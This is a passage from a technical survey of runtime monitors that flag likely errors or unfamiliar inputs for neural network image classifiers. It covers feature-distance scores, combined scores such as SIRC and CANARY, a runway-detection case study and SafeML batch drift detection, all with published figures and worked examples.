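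In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues replace a box's minimum and maximum values with typical ranges. For each class, they compute the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values and treat values within two standard deviations of the mean as normal. The monitor rejects the classifier's output for a new input if too few neurons have normal values. Outliers affect these ranges less than they affect a box, but the monitor ignores how neurons vary together.

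Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues found in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (2024) that this omission matters when the task is finding the classifier's own errors. They set each threshold to accept 90% of correct outputs, so a monitor that rejected inputs at random would catch about 10% of errors. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, voting by neurons in the last hidden layer caught only 5.2% of errors, worse than chance. Dividing each class into clusters first, as the box monitor does, raised this to 21.7%. A full Gaussian model with correlations, similar to Lee and colleagues' method, caught 24.2%. On traffic signs, clustering raised the share from 21.7% to 49.9%, but none of these monitors caught more than half of the errors on either dataset.

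An even coarser description records only which neurons are active. Many networks use neurons whose output is either zero or positive, so a layer with outputs (0.8, 0, 2.1, 0.3) has the activation pattern 1011. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed in 2019 to store the patterns of the training inputs and to reject an input whose pattern is not close to a stored one. If closeness means the number of positions that differ, the monitor score for a new pattern b is

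score(b) = the smallest number of positions in which b differs from a stored pattern

If 1011 and 1010 are stored, the pattern 0010 has a score of 1 and 0100 has a score of 3. The patterns don't record how strongly a neuron is active, so activations of 0.01 and 2.1 count as the same. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns. The original method stores patterns in a compact structure called a binary decision diagram, but Henzinger and colleagues say it scales only to layers with a few neurons.

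### Monitors trained on internal activations

The methods so far describe normal features and flag departures from them. A monitor can also learn from examples of errors, as ConfidNet does with the features of a single layer. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) uses five layers of a ResNet-50 and treats their activations as a signal that changes from layer to layer.

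At each of the five points, the monitor computes 112 numbers. A short-time Fourier transform provides 64 of them, which measure how rapidly values fluctuate across the activations. Wavelets provide another 32, which measure variation at several scales. The other 16 are summary statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five sets in order and outputs a probability that the classifier is wrong. It trains first on natural errors, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, then on adversarial images, and finally on a mixture.

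The design is based on the idea that the frequency content of the activations changes more abruptly between layers when the classifier makes an error. Arunan J found that the measure of this change averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct outputs, a difference of only 1.9%. Individual inputs varied far more, with standard deviations of about 1. If the values are roughly normally distributed, this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 0.54.

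The complete monitor's AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.79 over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, where 0.500 is no better than chance. On a smaller ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.519. In the best-documented run, removing the Fourier part raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, so the results do not show that the frequency analysis helps.

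The comparison with other scores may also be unreliable. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.505 for the MSP and 0.327 for the Mahalanobis distance, on a classifier with 94% accuracy. Kalita and Singh measured 0.920 for the MSP on their CIFAR-10 networks, which is higher than the spectral monitor's average. The training errors and test errors also come from the same CIFAR-10 validation set, and if they overlap, the two good runs may partly reflect memorized examples.

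This kind of analysis can be fast and use little memory. The monitor takes 15 milliseconds per image, 13 of them to compute the signal features, and its 1.3 million parameters occupy 5.2 MB.

### Dependence on the network and the layer

A feature score that works well on one network can fail on another with similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet networks on five collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. SwinV2-B and ViT-B16 are transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ResNet-50.

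| Score | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ViT-B16 | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 47.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 34.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 44.5% |

Müller and Hein attribute the failures of the plain Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vectors. In networks such as SwinV2-B, the length varies far more than it would under Gaussian distributions, both within classes and between them. Inputs with short vectors get small distances whether or not they resemble the training data. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why the monitor sometimes accepts them.

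The proposed remedy is to normalize the features, as the nearest-neighbour method does. On SwinV2-B, the plain distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, and the normalized one failed none. Normalization improved the results on 41 of the 44 networks. The ViT-B16 in the table is one of the exceptions, because its feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

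These results also suggest that normalization contributes to the nearest-neighbour method's large advantage over the Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues normalized the features for their own method but not for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50 in the table, normalization removes a gap of almost 50 points. It may not explain the whole advantage, since their method also beat a Mahalanobis method designed for contrastive training.

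The best layer to monitor varies too. Hashemi and colleagues trained a network on some of the ten handwritten digits and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. Their per-neuron monitor detected 44.6% of these at the fifth of eight layers and 73.5% at the eighth. Combining the last four layers raised detection to 80.0%, but the share of alarms that were false also rose from 6.4% to 9.8%. Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers. The test images may explain the difference, since unknown digits have the same strokes and background as known ones and only the later layers separate them well, while pictures from another collection can differ in basic texture and colour.

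Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and transformers. For detecting errors on familiar images, scores based on the softmax probabilities did best on both types of network. Feature scores were more competitive on unfamiliar images. On the convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit did best when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, and feature scores became more competitive as the images became less similar. On the transformers, scores based on residuals, including ViM, were among the best at every level of similarity.

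They also tried to predict a shortlist of about eight scores that would suit a network, using eight measurements of its training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. On ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, cutting the gap by 55% to 80%. But a developer would still have to identify the best score on the list, and on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For now, developers still seem to need to test several scores on their own network.

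### Memory and running time

A feature monitor's memory use depends on how much of the training data it keeps. The estimates below assume a classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, trained on a million images, with each number stored in four bytes.

| Monitor | What it stores | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | The 1,048 directions outside the principal subspace | 9 MB |
| Boxes | Two bounds per feature, one box per class | 16 MB |
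| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Activation patterns | One bit per feature and image, uncompressed | 256 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | Every training feature vector | 8.2 GB |

The nearest-neighbour monitor needs 8.2 GB of memory, which could be too much for a small device in a drone or a car. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the stored vectors worked about as well, accepting 54.3% of unfamiliar images compared with 54.7% for the full set. That would reduce the memory to about 82 MB.

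The Mahalanobis distance needs less memory than the full nearest-neighbour search, but it was slower in the same experiments. Processing an image took about 7.0 milliseconds with the MSP, 10.3 with the full nearest-neighbour search and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis distance. With 1% of the vectors, the nearest-neighbour monitor was as fast as the MSP.

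## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions, and monitors that combine signals

A monitor is meant to reject wrong outputs, but researchers have tested many distance scores on OOD detection, the task of telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that this task is only a stand-in for finding errors, and that it assumes a network will be right on inputs similar to its training data and wrong on others. They see no need for the stand-in when testing a monitor, because anyone with a labelled test set can check which of the classifier's outputs are wrong and count how many of those the monitor rejects.

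This argument is about how monitors are tested. A Mahalanobis distance or an energy score can be computed the same way in both settings, but the monitor should reject a different set of inputs in each.

### Unfamiliar but correct, familiar but wrong

The first difficulty is that no natural boundary separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and ran a ResNet-34 on each version.

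| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If images at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector will reject about four correct outputs for every error. If they count as familiar, it will accept every output, and a fifth of them are wrong. Setting the OOD threshold at factor 3 or 4 changes the proportions, but the classifier doesn't switch from right to wrong at any one factor.

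Other definitions don't solve the problem. In one benchmark, two people labeled images as OOD, but the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Another definition calls a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This is unambiguous, but it applies to a whole set and a particular model, so a monitor can't use it to decide what to do with a single image.

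Even with an agreed boundary, the two tasks would differ. The network can label an unfamiliar input correctly, as it did with a cat at factor 4 in the brightness test, and rejecting such inputs reduces availability. It can also mislabel a familiar input, such as an unaltered picture of a frog in the same test, and accepting that prediction leaves a hazard.

### A perfect OOD detector

Guérin and colleagues then asked how well a perfect OOD detector would find errors. They could simulate its decisions because they knew which source each test image came from. They paired each of three familiar collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers) with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

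On new classes, every rejection was justified, because a classifier cannot give the right label to an object it has no class for. But the median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. On altered and adversarial images, recall was lower, and many of the rejected outputs were correct.

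The 0.93 depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6.3% of familiar images, as the ResNet-34 did, and half of all inputs come from new classes. A perfect OOD detector then catches 1 / 1.063, or 94%, of the errors. If only 50 of 1,000 inputs come from new classes, the classifier makes 50 errors on those and about 60 on the other 950, so the same detector catches only 45%. New classes are probably much rarer than half of all inputs in most applications, so the simulated result seems optimistic.

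Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the task is finding errors or detecting OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 scenarios, using the test labels to set thresholds. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out in the OOD tests. The benefits of ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before the classifier computes its logits, were also clearest when the task was finding errors. A developer who relied on OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for finding errors.

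Guérin and colleagues hold that perfect OOD detection would not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* criticizes the same practice on different grounds, arguing that scores taken from a classifier cannot achieve perfect detection. Learning to tell cats from trucks does not require a network to learn what separates either from a dog. In one experiment, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three classes a ResNet-18 had been trained on (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with an AUROC of 0.537.

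The paper also estimated the best result that any score based on a network's features could achieve. It trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real monitor has. Even on the largest network tested, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 for a difficult set of new classes. Actual scores did worse, largely because they gave weight to features that did not help. The helpful features also differed from one unfamiliar collection to another, so a developer cannot select them in advance.

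### The case for checking familiarity

OOD detection is still useful, most clearly for inputs from new classes. The classifier gets every such input wrong, so rejecting them never discards a correct prediction. Developers can also count these errors without labels, as long as they know that the objects belong to none of the classifier's classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety claims hold only in the context they were made for, and it describes OOD detection as a way to recognize when a system has left that context. In its example, a car built for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign detector might happen to read the sign correctly, but its test results give no grounds for relying on that.

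A check that examines only the input also works with any classifier, and a fault inside the network cannot disable it. Dario and colleagues want to reserve the name "OOD monitor" for such checks. They class any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs as an OMS monitor, including the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ViM and the energy score, even though most of these began as OOD methods. An alarm from an OMS monitor could mean that the input is unusual or that the network has processed an ordinary input incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two.

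Here, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one that the classifier gets wrong, as Guérin and colleagues define it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead calls an input OMS when the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its output normally relies on. By that definition, an input to a landing system would be out of scope if the output did not rely on features of the runway, even if the output was correct.

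Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in tests of error detection, which researchers rarely do. They object only to scoring a monitor by whether it recognized those inputs as unfamiliar. It seems right to judge the whole monitor by the errors it stops, and to include a familiarity check in it where new classes or untested conditions are likely.

### Rejecting when any check fires

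The simplest way to combine signals is to give each its own threshold and reject an output if any score exceeds its threshold. One monitor for a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans works this way.

Each added check can only increase the number of rejections. If two checks each reject 10% of correct outputs, the combined false alarm rate is between 10% and 20%, depending on how much their alarms overlap. It is 19% if the alarms are independent. Overlap limits the combined recall in a similar way, so a second check helps most when it catches errors that the first one misses.

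In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of scores, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for errors on familiar inputs, and accepted an output only if both scores passed. They counted accepting any unfamiliar input, or any error on a familiar one, as a failure. Pairs did substantially better than single scores when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but adding an OOD score to the MSP helped little when the images were similar to it.

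Their main measure favours pairs by design, because it uses the two thresholds that give the best balance between accepting correct outputs and excluding failures. Either threshold can be set so that its check never fires, so a pair cannot score lower than either of its members. A pair can score lower in a deployed monitor, because the developer has to fix both thresholds before seeing the inputs.

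### Checks in series

Checks can also run one after another, each passing on only the inputs it accepts. If no check's decision depends on earlier checks, this rejects the same inputs as running all the checks at once and rejecting any input that fails at least one. The order affects computing time and the information available about the cause of an alarm.

The runway study by Dario and colleagues used this arrangement. Its position and image checks run before the detector, which saves computation when they reject an image. The position check uses fixed rules on the aircraft's distance and angles, so engineers can verify it more easily than a statistical monitor. The image check measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all training images. The internal check is a box monitor built only from correct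 detections.

The table shows how the monitors performed alone and together. The first three columns of figures are shares of all 2,212 images. The last two columns convert them into shares of errors and of correct outputs.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
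| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Position + image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Position + internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| Image + internal | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the combined gain is 9.7%, about a quarter less than the sum of 12.7%, because the monitors' successes overlap. The separate reductions in availability add up to 37.5%, and the combined reduction is 31.1%, only about a sixth less. In this test, the monitors' false alarms overlapped less than their successes did.

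The recall and false alarm rates show a bigger weakness, which is that the position and image checks were hardly more likely to reject errors than correct outputs. Random rejection would have achieved most of their safety gain. Only the internal check was clearly selective. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the position check, because it counts every rejected correct detection as a loss. Some of those detections were outside the conditions in which the system was supposed to operate, and a designer may want them rejected anyway.

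### What happens under heavy corruption

Dario and colleagues also applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The position check could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows some of the image check's results.

| Corruption | Images with detector errors | Safety gain | Availability cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
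| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Brightness, heavy | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, heavy | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 100% |

Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images that the monitor rejects. In five of the 15 cases, the sum is 100%, which means the monitor rejected every image. This reduces the residual hazard to zero, but so would switching the detector off. In one of these cases, medium defocus blur, the detector was right on 57.9% of the images, but the system could use none of them.

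Dario and colleagues accept this behaviour as a precaution because they consider such corruption rare in practice. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to find the runway and the corruption is in fact rare, but fog is common at some airports.

The internal check did much worse on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Under heavy noise it rejected only 6% of the errors but 46% of the correct outputs, which is far worse than rejecting at random. Noise changes the features this check depends on, which is a good reason to remove badly corrupted images before they reach it. The image check also did poorly under medium frosted blur, rejecting 16% of errors and 22% of correct outputs, perhaps because this corruption has little effect on the four properties the check measures. With both checks running, the system still accepted wrong outputs for 27.5% of those images.

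### Fusing the scores

The third approach combines the scores into one number and applies a single threshold. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best rule would be if a designer knew the exact distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is to reject an input x when

r(x) + μ g(x) > λ

Here r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's label if the input is familiar. For a plain classifier, this is the probability of an error. The ratio g(x) measures how much more likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. The weight μ depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how much harm they do, and λ is the rejection threshold.

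Suppose an accepted error has a loss of 1, whether the input is familiar or not. Rejecting a familiar input has a loss of 0.1, rejecting an unfamiliar one has no loss, and 5% of inputs are unfamiliar. Then μ is 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, and λ is 0.1. Consider an input with a 6% chance of error and a ratio g of 1. Its score is 0.06 + 0.053 = 0.113, which exceeds λ, so the best rule rejects it. Two separate checks, each with a limit of 0.1, would both accept it. Adding the two terms catches inputs that are moderately suspect on both counts, which separate thresholds miss.

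*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule of the same form. When accepting unfamiliar inputs carries no penalty, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the top class is not probable enough. At the other extreme, the rule depends only on how likely the input is under each distribution.

These results explain why one kind of score is not always enough. On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required each monitor to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. Among the accepted familiar inputs, the error rate was 13.3% with their combined score, compared with 14.3% and 15.7% with two single scores, each used alone. A third single score could not meet the requirements at any threshold.

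In practice, g is unknown because a developer has no sample of all the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up. A distance score has to stand in for g, and that score may be poor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a plain sum of the Mahalanobis distance and the MSP, after putting both on a common scale. The sum improved detection of unfamiliar textures on some networks but had no clear advantage on other datasets. ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat simpler methods either.

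*Know When to Abstain* describes all inputs with two distributions, one for those the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong, and derives scores from the ratio between them. This fits the aim of a monitor more directly than separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but the developer still has to estimate the two distributions from data that may not resemble the inputs the system will receive.

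Unlike separate checks, a fused score also hides whether the input was unfamiliar or the classifier was unsure, and the two may call for different fallbacks. But it needs only one threshold, and designers can give a weak second signal a small weight. With separate checks, every alarm from a weak check causes a rejection.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* how better OOD detection can make a monitor worse at finding errors. An OOD test treats all familiar images as one group, including those the classifier gets wrong. A scoring method can therefore do better on the test by giving those errors lower scores, closer to those of correct outputs, but a monitor needs errors to have higher scores so that it can reject them. A monitor also doesn't need to separate familiar errors from unfamiliar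 images, because it should reject both.

They showed this on ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which mislabelled 19% of ordinary test images. The table gives the share of bad outputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones, so lower is better. The last column gives the average over nine collections of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Errors on familiar images accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
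|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| Residual alone | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |

Energy and ViM accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the MSP did, but many more of the classifier's own errors. SIRC, short for "softmax information retaining combination", avoids this trade. It uses the MSP as its main score and lets a second score raise the alarm only when that score is unusual. With the residual as the second score, and a higher value meaning more reason to reject, the formula becomes

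SIRC = (1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(t − 3))

where t is the number of standard deviations by which the input's residual exceeds the average on familiar data. For an MSP of 0.94, an average residual (t = 0) gives a score of 0.063, almost the same as 1 − MSP. At t = 3 the score doubles to 0.12, and at t = 5 it reaches 0.50. For most familiar inputs the second factor stays close to 1, so the MSP's ranking of them hardly changes.

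Xia and Bouganis contrast this with two simpler formulas. A weighted sum gives the second score the same influence everywhere, so using it to catch unfamiliar inputs also disturbs the ranking of familiar ones. A product disturbs that ranking most among confident outputs, and adding a constant to one of the scores completely changes how the product behaves.

SIRC is also less vulnerable to a bad second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than chance. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of those frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. A version of SIRC that combined the residual with entropy accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone.

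### CANARY, step by step

CANARY, the detector proposed in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also adds a residual to the MSP, but it asks whether the residual is normal for the class that the classifier has predicted. Its preparation uses only training images that the classifier got right. For a new image, it works as follows:

1. Take the image's feature vector and remove the directions in which the training features vary most. On the transformer ViT-B/16, this removes 512 of 768 dimensions and leaves a residual vector of 256 numbers.
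2. Compare this vector with the stored residuals of the predicted class. The distance d to the 100th-nearest one measures how unusual the image is for that class.
3. Convert d into a percentile. The value s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, so 0.01 means that only 1% were more unusual. Convert the MSP in the same way into s_m, the share of those images with the same or lower confidence.
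4. Combine the two values with a weight w.

Written so that a higher score means more reason to reject, the combination is

CANARY = −w ln s_m − (1 − w) ln s_r

For an image with middling confidence (s_m = 0.5) and a middling residual (s_r = 0.5), the score is 0.69 whatever the weight. If the residual is instead very unusual (s_r = 0.01), the score rises to 0.89 with a weight of 0.95 and to 1.87 with a weight of 0.70. The developer chooses the weight w that best separates errors from correct outputs on ordinary validation images, and does not need examples of unfamiliar inputs.

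The first two steps differ from ViM, which uses only the residual's length and ignores the predicted class. The method removes the main directions because, according to the paper, they mostly separate the classes, which the MSP already reflects. The paper's experiments support this. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the residual was the only signal, but by only about 0.2 points when the residual was combined with the MSP. Comparing by class still helped on photos chosen because they fool classifiers, where comparing with all classes sometimes lowered the combined AUROC.

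Nearest-neighbour distance was a safer choice than a fitted distribution. The residuals of each class were close to Gaussian on ViT-B/16 but had many more extreme values on the four other main networks. No single fitted distribution worked best on all five, but nearest-neighbour distance always ranked at or near the top.

The main tests covered five networks, each on 77 sets of images. Seventy-five sets contained corrupted ImageNet pictures, one set for each combination of 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. The other two contained the photos that fool classifiers, and drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. CANARY's AUROC for detecting errors matched or beat the MSP's in 379 of the 385 cases and was never more than 0.0002 below it. SIRC with the residual matched or beat the MSP in only 215 cases and was as much as 0.039 below it in the others, although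 its average AUROC on ResNet-50 was very slightly higher than CANARY's.

The average gains were small. AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4, which had the largest average gain. Out of 10,000 pairs of one error and one correct output, CANARY would rank about 8 more pairs correctly on ViT-B/16 and 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain on any reported image group was on renditions, where EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

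CANARY is reliable partly because its design keeps it close to the MSP. With a weight of 1 it would rank inputs exactly as the MSP does, and the weights chosen were between 0.70 and 0.95. Relying mostly on the MSP seems justified, since distances alone could fail badly in these tests. On ViT-B/16, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.494 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.423, both worse than chance.

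### The headroom law

The better the MSP already ranked errors on ordinary validation images, the smaller CANARY's gain tended to be on the shifted ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* calls this the headroom law. The table lists nine ImageNet networks, starting with the one whose MSP ranked errors worst.

| Network | Accuracy | MSP's AUROC on ordinary images | Weight on MSP | CANARY's average gain in AUROC |
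|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.0088 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.0079 |
| ViT-B/16, second version | 85.1% | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.0042 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.0045 |
| DINOv2 | 83.8% | 0.874 | 0.95 | 0.0019 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0012 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0011 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.0008 |
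| ViT-L/16 | 85.8% | 0.884 | 0.95 | 0.0010 |

The law concerns how well the MSP ranks errors, which differs from the classifier's accuracy. ResNet-50 is the least accurate network in the table, yet it gained very little because its MSP already ranked its errors well. ConvNeXt-B gained more than four times as much as ViT-L/16, although the two have the same accuracy.

The two versions of ViT-B/16 provide the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the final stage of training. The second version is slightly more accurate (85.1% versus 84.5%), but its MSP ranks errors less well. CANARY's gain on the second version was about five times as large as on the first.

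A developer can use this pattern to predict roughly how much CANARY will help. If the MSP ranks errors well on validation images, CANARY will probably add little. But it also needs little memory or time. On ViT-B/16, it uses about 0.6 GB of memory and takes 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

The law is an observed regularity that nobody has derived, and according to the paper it may take a different form for other networks or other kinds of shift. The exact numbers seem to differ between datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC of 0.875 on ordinary images, about the same as for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but the gain on corrupted images was 0.0044 instead of 0.0012.

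A better weight also cannot help CANARY when an unusual image produces features typical of the wrong class, because the image's residual looks normal and the combined score gives no extra warning. The tests changed the appearance of objects in many ways but used only classes that the networks knew. They therefore provide little evidence of how CANARY would handle new classes, which are the strongest reason for a separate familiarity check.

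## Monitoring batches of inputs for drift from the training data

Some monitors check a batch, or window, of recent inputs for drift, a change in the distribution of the incoming data. A single input cannot show drift, because even in normal conditions a camera sometimes takes a dark picture. But if 5% of the training pictures were dark and 60 of the last 100 are, conditions have almost certainly changed.

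Measuring the classifier's accuracy on recent inputs would be the most direct check, but it requires labels, which often arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after it approved the loan. Batch monitors therefore use data that is available immediately, such as the inputs and the classifier's scores.

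An alarm from a batch monitor is a reason to doubt every output in the window, but it does not identify the wrong ones. An operator can respond by temporarily not relying on the classifier, but a batch monitor cannot replace one that judges single outputs.

### SafeML

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed a batch monitor that works with any type of classifier. It has four steps:

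1. Before release, store the cumulative distribution of every feature for each class in the training data. For any value x, this gives the share of training values at or below x.
2. In use, collect new inputs in a buffer and group them by predicted class, since their true classes are unknown.
3. When the buffer holds enough inputs, compute the cumulative distributions for each group and measure how far they are from the stored ones.
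4. If the distance is below a threshold, trust the classifier. If it is slightly above, collect more data. If it is far above, hand over to a human or a backup system.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_train(x)|

Suppose the feature is brightness, the training values for a class are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the new values are 30, 40, 50 and 60.

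| Brightness x | Training values at or below x | New values at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The largest gap is 50%, so the KS distance is 0.5.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the values in one set would have to move to match the other set. For two sets of equal size, one can sort both and average the gaps between values in the same position. For example, each value in {10, 20, 30, 40} moves by 20 to match {30, 40, 50, 60}, so the distance is 20.

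If the last new value is 140 instead of 60, the Wasserstein distance doubles to (20 + 20 + 20 + 100) / 4 = 40, but the KS distance stays at 0.5 because it does not depend on how far away an extreme value is. The KS distance always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the feature.

Even without drift, a batch will differ a little from the training data by chance. Later versions of SafeML therefore convert the distance into a p-value by bootstrapping (drawing many random samples from existing data). *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) defines the p-value as the share of resampled sets that are at least as far from the training data as the new inputs are. If 4 of 1,000 resampled sets are that far away, the p-value is 0.004.

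The first version of SafeML handled only classification of tabular data, according to *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), which extends the method to forecasting. Other extensions cover images and the internal features of neural networks. Arshadizadeh and colleagues apply the test to single traffic-sign images by treating the pixels of each image as the batch. The test flagged misclassified signs, but also some correctly classified ones. With only one image, it also cannot distinguish an unusually dark picture from a lasting change in lighting.

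### Choosing the window and the threshold

KS distances computed on small windows are noisy. If the training set is large and nothing has drifted, the distance for 100 new inputs will exceed about 0.14 in 5% of cases. For 400 inputs, that threshold falls to about 0.07. A window with four times as many inputs can therefore reveal a shift half as large, but it takes four times as long to fill.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. A power analysis calculates how many samples the test needs to reach a desired power. For a difference between two averages, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 / d² samples for 80% power, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. A difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64 samples per group, and a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation requires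 about 400.

In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues introduced the first systematic method for choosing SafeML's window size and distance threshold. They tested it in a driving simulator, with classifiers trained on data from safe, moderate and dangerous driving. To choose the window size, they measured the distance d between the training and test data and ran a power analysis, which showed that they needed at most 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120 samples, or four seconds of data at 30 frames per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in four seconds.

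The power analysis gives only a rough guide, because the difference between the training and test data may be larger or smaller than the drift in operation. A subtler drift would require a longer window. Grouping by class also leaves few samples in each group. With 43 classes of traffic sign, a buffer of 120 would hold fewer than three inputs per class on average.

A window can also be too long. When Aslansefat and colleagues ran SafeML on simulated network traffic, one class had too few samples to produce a meaningful difference in a window of 1,500. They suggest a shorter window for such cases.

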